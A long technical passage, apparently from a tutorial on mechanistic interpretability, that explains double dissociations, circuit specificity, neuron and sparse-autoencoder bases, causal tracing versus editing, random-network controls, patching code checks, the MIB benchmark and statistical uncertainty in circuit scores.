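| Ablated circuit | Loss on indirect objects | Loss on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found for indirect objects | 60 | 5 |
| Circuit found for addition | 8 | 70 |
| Circuit that both tasks need | 65 | 75 |

The first row alone is a single dissociation. It could arise because identifying indirect objects is easier to disrupt than addition, so that any moderate damage would lower that score first. The second row rules this out because the addition score falls far more there.

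*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose that both scores depend on a single shared resource, and that having more of it never lowers either score. The first ablation lowers the indirect-object score more than the second does, so it must leave less of the resource. But the second lowers the addition score more than the first does, so it must leave less than the first, which is a contradiction. Therefore no single shared resource of this kind can explain the results.

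A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks depend on different components, but weak evidence about what those components do. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, double dissociations can also emerge in distributed networks without separate modules. In a microprocessor, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs would form a perfect double dissociation, though neither is specialised for a game.

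### Comparing circuits across six tasks

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani made this comparison on a larger scale in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy science exam questions from the ARC benchmark, and answering hard ones from the same benchmark.

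To find each task's circuit, they first estimated how important every component was on each of 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

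Patching so many neurons separately would take too long, so the experiments used two approximations of patching. Both multiply the change in a component's activation between the clean and corrupted inputs by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to that activation. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates this response by averaging the gradient at five points between the two inputs. RelP (relevance patching) estimates it in one backward pass with modified rules.

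Li and Subramani measured three properties of the resulting circuits. The first is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If reuse is high, the important components are mostly the same from prompt to prompt.

The second is necessity, measured by setting the circuit's activations to zero on 200 new prompts. Since removing any large set of components may harm a network, they also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, designed to have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They then calculated

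necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact network

If the intact network gets 90% of answers right, and accuracy falls to 75% when the random set is ablated and to 30% when the circuit is ablated, the necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5.

The third property compares tasks:

specificity gap = loss on a task from ablating its own circuit − average loss on that task from ablating each other task's circuit

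In the invented example, the first two circuits have gaps of 60 − 8 = 52 points for indirect objects and 70 − 5 = 65 points for addition. With only two tasks, the proof about shared resources requires a clearly positive gap on both.

| Components | Discovery method | Median reuse (%) | Average necessity | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
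| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across a task's prompts but hardly specific to that task. Ablating another task's circuit harms performance on the task nearly as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but only a small part of each prompt's circuit recurs across the task's prompts.

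The average gap is useful because it allows for some tasks being easier to disrupt and some circuits doing more damage on every task. If each loss were just the sum of these two effects, the gaps would average exactly zero over the six tasks. The neuron circuits' average gaps of 27 to 29 points must therefore have another explanation, and the obvious one is that the circuits are specific to their tasks.

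Overlap between circuits accounts for much of the contrast. The EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except for those of the two ARC tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to all six circuits. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token, and the other two attended to the tokens that mattered for each task.

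The components that two circuits don't share might still be specific to one task, so Li and Subramani ablated those separately. For most tasks, ablating these components harmed performance on the other tasks at least about as much as on their own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

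These results also weaken the case for inferring a shared algorithm from shared components. Merullo and colleagues had earlier made this inference after finding that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They may be right about those two tasks, since both involve picking an item out of a sentence. But addition and science questions also share many components, and it seems very unlikely that a network answers both in the same way.

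### What the comparison leaves open

A circuit with a specificity gap near zero can still contain specific components. EAP-IG included all 28 of Llama 3.2 3B's MLP blocks in the model's addition circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits for individual addition prompts contained an average of 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks. Ablating this much of a network would probably ruin performance on most tasks, which could hide the effect of a specialised head in the same circuit.

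The random control is also limited when a circuit contains every MLP block, because no set drawn from outside the circuit can have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. These circuits may therefore be necessary partly because MLP blocks are important in general. A fairer test would compare circuits with similar numbers of MLP blocks but different sets of heads.

The results behind the averages also differ between models. With RelP, circuits of heads and MLP blocks had specificity gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models, but between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

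Zero ablation is a smaller concern. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages over the task's corrupted prompts, the gaps rose slightly, to 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and to 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. Holding dozens of components at their averages can still put a network off distribution, but the contrast between the two kinds of circuit doesn't depend on using zero.

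It is less clear whether the results hold for other discovery methods. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The results are therefore evidence about the circuits that these methods find, and a circuit that researchers worked out by hand might be more specific to its task.

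Requiring components to recur across prompts can also exclude those that perform the task. Ablating the neuron circuit for identifying indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

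High reuse isn't good evidence of a mechanism for the task either, because components can evidently recur across a task's prompts before the model can do the task. In OLMo-2-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined, but accuracy on the tasks was around chance for most of training.

### Understandable neurons and specific neurons

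Li and Subramani's neuron results bear on a wider dispute about which parts of a network to study. Many researchers had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and argued that most neurons are understandable.

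In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this view at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drove each neuron and which later parts of the network used its output. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered much more than the rest.

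AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This second test is more demanding, because a description can pick out the right passages without capturing what the neuron contributes to them. To show that neurons are special, researchers also need to compare them with random directions, since agents may be able to find neat descriptions for those too. Tigges and colleagues include this baseline.

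A neuron can have one clear function without being specific to a task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" to the residual stream. It does this both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, so ablating it could harm the recall of two unrelated facts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is weak evidence of how many tasks use the same neuron at different times.

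Neurons like this might also explain why neuron circuits have such low reuse. If some neurons promote "Mary" and others promote "John", prompts with different answers will need different neurons even if the network solves them all in the same way. Researchers could test this by measuring reuse among prompts with the same right answer, or by comparing what the neurons do instead of which neurons they are.

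The sparsity result is less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number they had to keep rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. In the model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model needed 12% of its active neurons. Even a sparse set of neurons can therefore be too large to examine one by one, and sparsity on each token doesn't show whether different tasks use different neurons.

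The choice of text matters here as much as the choice of games did for the microprocessor. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing Goodfire's methods on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A neuron may have a different function on these inputs than on ordinary text.

Directions can also be less specific than they appear. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated task when added together. The first result shows that testing a direction at one strength can't establish that it is specific to a task. Because he trained the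 vectors to behave like this, neither result shows how common such directions are in practice.

### Whether locating a component shows where to intervene

Researchers often look for the component behind a behaviour so that they can change it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the embeddings of the subject in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the clean activations at one place at a time. If restoring an MLP layer's output brings back much of the answer's probability, that layer seems to help recall the fact. The paper also introduced ROME, a method for editing such facts, which Makelov and colleagues later examined.

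If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that tracing results barely predicted where editing worked.

The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose that layer 5 adds a vector p, which makes the model answer "Paris", and that layer 8 adds nothing relevant. Restoring layer 8's output would have no tracing effect. But an editor could change layer 8 so that it adds r − p, where r is a vector for "Rome". The stream would then contain

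p + (r − p) = r

and the model would answer "Rome", although layer 5 still recalls "Paris". The edit succeeds by cancelling the original fact, so its success doesn't reveal where the model stored that fact. Makelov and colleagues' finding that a ROME edit behaves much like an intervention along a single, possibly illusory direction points to the same conclusion.

Hase's result undermines the assumption that locating a fact precisely guarantees a good edit. It doesn't refute causal tracing as a way of finding which activations carry the fact, because tracing restores activations the network already calculates, while editing makes it calculate something new.

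Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to alter one fact may affect other behaviours if many tasks use the same matrix. They consider their results less relevant to interventions that change a direction in the activations, since these leave most of the component unchanged.

Recent work on neurons gives some support to choosing where to intervene by studying what a model's parts do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. Adding these neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Removing a fact looks harder, because in their first post they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

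A model may still contain the relevant information after an intervention makes it fail. Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who edits a component should therefore test whether the old answer returns under different prompts, and whether the model has become worse at unrelated tasks. They should also make the same edit in places where tracing found little effect, because if it works just as well there, its success is not evidence that they found the right component.

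## Running the tools on random networks and on networks with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain which components of a trained language model do a given job, so experiments on such models can't show how often a method is wrong. Researchers can measure errors on two kinds of test network. A network with random weights serves as a null control. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds there is a false attribution. In a network built to work in a known way, researchers can count both false attributions and the roles a method missed.

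### Random weights and a dead salmon

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They computed a map, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and computed the map again. If the two maps look alike, the map can't depend much on what the network learned. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), saliency maps can still look plausible after the weights are randomized.

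That paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. Without it, testing 10,000 places, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should produce about 500 of them.

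*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated "significantly" with whether the sentence was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is far better than chance and still no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

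For those cases, the paper proposes running the whole analysis again on many randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

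| Property | Network | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better, although every layer easily beats guessing |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers are significantly better |

### What a random network still contains

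A good score on a random network can reflect real information. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it. A probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The average therefore does contain information about sentiment, but it would be an error to say that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

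*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point for parts of speech, since the word vectors already contain much of that information, and it survives a pass through random layers. The important quantity is how much the trained network adds.

The geography experiment shows how to measure this, because it kept Pythia's learned word vectors and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 38% for a probe after the random layers. Random layers evidently lose some information, so a trained layer could beat them just by passing on the word vectors intact. Anyone who claims that a layer computes something new should therefore compare it with the word vectors as well as with a random layer.

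Different kinds of randomisation test different claims.

| What the experimenter randomises | What survives | What a better score without the randomisation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training made a difference |
| Every layer, but not the word vectors | Everything in the learned word vectors | The trained layers add information or preserve it better |
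| One block | Everything the other layers learned | The training of that block matters |
| The axes, by rotating the activations at one layer | All distances and angles between activations | The finding is about individual neurons and not only about directions |
| The labels | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the labels |

Randomising the whole network is less useful for ablation and patching. GPT-2 small with random weights has no systematic preference for "Mary" over "John", so there is no preference for an ablation to remove. The patching score also becomes unstable, because its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is close to zero. Randomising one component and leaving the rest trained works better. Makelov and colleagues did this when they showed that patching a direction in an MLP block could change the answer even if the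 block's weights were random.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". A trained network can beat a random one even when the explanation of how it works is wrong. Methods that involve a lot of fitting may fail even this test. Sutter and colleagues, for example, perfectly aligned random language models with an algorithm for identifying indirect objects.

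### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers also ablate and patch features that they obtain from sparse autoencoders, so they need to know whether these features reflect something in the network. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f sets small values to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. The encoder weights, W_enc, determine when a feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder, W_dec, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimises

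‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Other versions limit the number of active features directly.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on random transformers and found features that seemed interpretable. A random transformer's activations still depend on the input words, so a feature might be easy to describe because it responds to one word. The result shows that a clear description is poor evidence that the network learned a computation, though the description may be accurate.

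Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random, in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature has a random direction, and training can change only when it is active.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that activate each feature are random. Training can change the threshold and the direction.
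- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions start random and can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

They used four scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what always predicting the average would score. For interpretability, one language model writes a description of a feature and another uses it to predict which passages activate the feature. For probing, a classifier must detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single most relevant feature. For editing, the experimenter copies feature values from one city to another, aiming, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

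The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where each autoencoder had 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. These results are averages over three training runs of one type of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
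| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that random autoencoders match trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But each random figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The frozen decoder did best on probing and the soft-frozen one on editing, and neither did as well on the other. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they reconstructed the activations better in all 30.

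The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction)

where the two directions are at right angles. It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given real feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is practically zero. That rules out a close match, but the learned part could still do much of the work. In their favour, the editing score was still 0.681 when they required a similarity of 0.95, which leaves a learned part of only about 0.31.

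The editing results on the other layers are weak evidence either way. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact alone but fail to change the chosen one. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. One frozen decoder for Llama had an explained variance of 0 and probing at exactly chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The baselines come close to the trained autoencoders on these layers because neither can edit facts well.

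The probing result is more persuasive. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some feature is likely to track a concept by chance, and the frozen decoder scored only about 0.03 lower. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores, not sparse autoencoders as such. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score.

### Checks on the code

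Before testing a method on a network with a known circuit, it makes sense to test the software on cases where the right result follows from how a transformer works. Software errors can change published conclusions. For example, Cooney and colleagues traced a lie detector's reported success to an apparent mistake in the released code.

Patching software usually relies on hooks, which are functions that the experimenter attaches to chosen points in the network to save or replace the activations there. Four checks catch many mistakes.

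| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | Nothing changes |
| Patch the whole residual stream, at every token position, after any one layer | The output equals that of the run the activations came from |
| Patch one head and inspect the residual stream just after that layer's heads | The stream changes by the head's new output minus its old one |
| Patch one position and inspect earlier layers and earlier positions | Nothing changes |

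Patching a run with its own activations exposes code that saves from one layer or position and writes to another. It can't expose a hook that does nothing, because that also leaves the output unchanged. Replacing the full residual stream with the stream from another run does expose such a hook. Everything later in the network depends only on the stream, so the patched run has to reproduce the other run's output exactly, which is a score of 1 on the recovery scale used for denoising. Both prompts need the same number of tokens, and patching only the last position isn't enough before the final layer, because later heads take information from the other positions.

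Hooks are easy to put in the wrong place. Attention heads and MLP blocks work from a rescaled copy of the residual stream. If an experimenter patches that copy instead of the stream, the next component receives the new values but the stream carries the old ones forward, and the full-stream check fails. In GPT-2 small, an experimenter who means to patch one head may hook the output of the whole attention layer, which replaces the output of all twelve heads. Patching a run with itself wouldn't reveal this mistake, but comparing the change in the stream with the output of the intended head would. Code written for one model may also be wrong for another. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP block in a layer take their input from the same stream in parallel, so there is no point between them where an experimenter could patch the MLP block's input.

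Numerical precision can cause smaller errors. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If the logits are in this range, an effect of 0.02 on a single prompt usually disappears or shows up as a change of 0.125. The result of a long sum also depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the number of prompts processed together. A correct program may therefore not give a difference of exactly zero. The experimenter can run the checks in 32-bit precision, report the largest difference, and treat any effect of similar size as noise.

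Passing these checks shows only that the software makes the intended change. A correctly implemented patch can still lead to a wrong conclusion about what a component does.

### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows what every component does, so researchers can check a circuit-finding method's output against the correct circuit. But compiled weights are unlike trained ones. InterpBench (2024) instead provides test networks trained to implement known circuits.

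*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, takes the same approach with one network trained to identify indirect objects through known connections. Each method scores every connection, and the AUROC measures how well these scores separate the circuit's connections from the others.

The benchmark also covers four ordinary language models, including GPT-2 small, on indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and science questions. Nobody knows the right circuit for these, so the benchmark measures faithfulness instead. If m is the logit difference, with activations outside the circuit patched in from a prompt that has a different answer, then

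f = (m of the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full network − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the full network scores 4, the network with everything ablated scores −4 and the circuit scores 2. Then f is 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots f against circuit size. The area under the curve is the performance ratio, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit–model distance, which is zero if circuits of every size behave just like the full network. A circuit with a score of 6 has an f of 1.25, which improves the performance ratio but worsens the distance.

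The table compares some of the methods on indirect objects. Edge attribution patching approximates exact patching with gradients, and integrated gradients refine the approximation.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance in Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
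| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Training a mask that selects connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

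Most methods did far better than random scores, which is good evidence that they find something real. A version of edge attribution patching that applies integrated gradients to the inputs did best on average over all tasks.

However, a method that finds faithful circuits may not find a known circuit. Exact patching had the best result in the table on GPT-2 small but the worst on the known circuit, where it usually ranked connections outside the circuit above those inside it. *MIB* offers two possible reasons: exact patching is slow, so it ran on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The second reason seems more likely, because too few examples would normally pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. The result could also be peculiar to this network, since it was the only one tested with a known circuit.

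The choice of ablation affects the two columns in opposite ways. Switching from counterfactual prompts to mean ablation slightly improved edge attribution patching on the known circuit but made its distance in GPT-2 small almost ten times as large. The benchmark measures faithfulness with counterfactual prompts, which favours methods that also search with them. This may explain part of those methods' lead on language models.

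### Known variables and later results

A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a particular variable inside an activation. For addition, the proposed variable is whether to carry a one. Replacing only the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32, because 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. The score is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

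Distributed alignment search, which learns directions to patch, did best throughout. On the easier science questions in Gemma 2 2B, it changed the position of the answer as predicted in 76% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for selecting ordinary neurons and 54% for selecting sparse autoencoder features. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the benchmark tested the four S-inhibition heads. The best match using whole heads assigned the position of the repeated name to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name itself to head 8.10. Using directions within the heads gave a better match.

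The carry was much harder to find. Distributed alignment search averaged 56% in Gemma and 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. *MIB* suggests that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a way that linear directions can't capture. These are trained models and the variable is only a hypothesis, so a low score could mean that the method missed the variable or that the variable isn't there. This part of the benchmark can therefore compare methods but can't measure how often they miss a variable that is there.

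Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three other teams used the benchmark to test eight methods for finding circuits. One method combined the scores of several existing methods and raised the performance ratio on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly, on average, than the full network did, so this increase doesn't bring them closer to the network's own behaviour.

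Another team kept only connections whose estimated effect had the same sign across repeated samples of the data. On the indirect-object task, this method had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Qwen. The best earlier methods had the same distances, so this task leaves almost no room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the method had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching. A third team's method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen.

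The published results don't include scores for any of these submissions on the network with the known circuit. They show progress in finding faithful circuits, but not necessarily correct ones.

Another team improved the search for variables, partly by using nonlinear functions, and Arad and colleagues describe the gain as significant. But flexible functions can fit random networks too, so the method needs a random-network control before anyone can attribute the gain to the models.

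### Why success may not carry over

Compiled networks mostly lack interaction effects, one of the main difficulties in studying real networks. These effects make a component's measured importance depend on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested for them in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 programs, no component had an interaction above 0.00001 on any pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

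This follows from how Tracr builds a network. It stores each of the program's variables in its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each later step receives only the variables it needs. Patching one component therefore affects only the steps that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those steps also uses something else that differs between the two inputs. For example, if a step compares two counts, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

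Without interactions, noising and denoising give every component the same score, and no backup component changes its effect when another fails. Tests on most compiled programs therefore can't reveal the kind of error that occurs in GPT-2 small, where noising ranks name mover 9.6 among the most harmful heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of compiled models probably don't reflect the conditions in real transformers.

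Even complete knowledge of a network may not settle what the right circuit is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two components, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either component is 1. A alone always gives the right output when B is ablated to zero, and B alone does when A is ablated. Either single-component circuit would count as incomplete against an answer key that lists both components, although each circuit is perfectly faithful. Further interventions can rule out both of these circuits. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, which a circuit containing only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way. A benchmark therefore has to specify the interventions whose effects a circuit should predict, as well as the components that belong to it.

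Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers generate the test data. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and average number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

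On Gemma's activations, TopK autoencoders with frozen parts again scored close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data, but by their own argument these scores can't show whether an autoencoder has found the real features, so they can't show that TopK has missed them. The fall from 99.9% to 43% is better evidence that success on simple data may not carry over to other data, because that test had known answers.

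Failure on a simple known network is more informative than success. If a method can't find a circuit that has no interactions or backups, researchers have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success would be more informative if the known networks contained the difficulties of trained ones, such as backup heads that respond to an ablation and variables that share directions in the residual stream.

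## How much results change with data, settings and approximations

Even if a method finds the right circuit in a test network, the components that look important in a language model may change when researchers use another sample of prompts, different settings or a faster approximation.

### Scores as estimates

A component's score is usually its average effect over many pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. Researchers can test only a sample of the pairs they are interested in, so the score is an estimate of the average over all of them. If the effects have a standard deviation of s across n independent pairs, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is s/√n. With a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the standard error is 0.06 logits for 100 pairs and about 0.02 for 1,000.

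No such formula exists for a whole circuit, so researchers use the bootstrap. They draw n pairs at random from their original n, putting each one back before drawing the next, and repeat the analysis on the new dataset. Suppose five pairs give effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.4. One resample might contain 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.54, while another might average 0.2. Researchers draw a thousand or more resamples and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as a 95% confidence interval.

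These intervals can be wide enough that a result could either pass or fail. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) scores how well a model's activations separate 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, and uses 3.5 as the threshold for a pass. The intervals for 26 of its 42 results included that threshold.

The simple bootstrap also assumes that the pairs are independent, but prompts built from the same template aren't. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) therefore resamples the templates and then the items within each one. It has only three or four groups of templates, so the resulting intervals are rough too, and the paper reports simpler ones alongside them. The original indirect object prompts have a similar weakness because they come from only 15 templates.

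To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

If one circuit contains connections a, b, c and d, and another contains b, c, d and e, they share three of the five distinct connections, so J is 0.6. Two circuits of equal size need to share about 89% of their connections to reach 0.8. Differences in size also lower J. For a circuit of 10 connections and one of 28, J can't exceed 0.36, even if the larger circuit contains all ten.

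### Estimating patching effects from gradients

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and exact patching needs a separate run for each of them on every pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient of the score with respect to every activation at once. If a is an activation on the clean input, a′ is its value on the corrupted input and M is the score, then

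exact effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient comes from the clean run, so the estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate from a to a′.

This assumption fails badly when M has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose M = 1/(1 + e^−a), with a = 8 and a′ = 0. Patching lowers M from 1.00 to 0.50. But the gradient at a = 8 is only 0.0003, so the estimated effect is −0.003, and someone who relied on it would miss the component's role.

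Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over m points between the two inputs:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (1/m) × (sum of ∂M/∂a at the m points)

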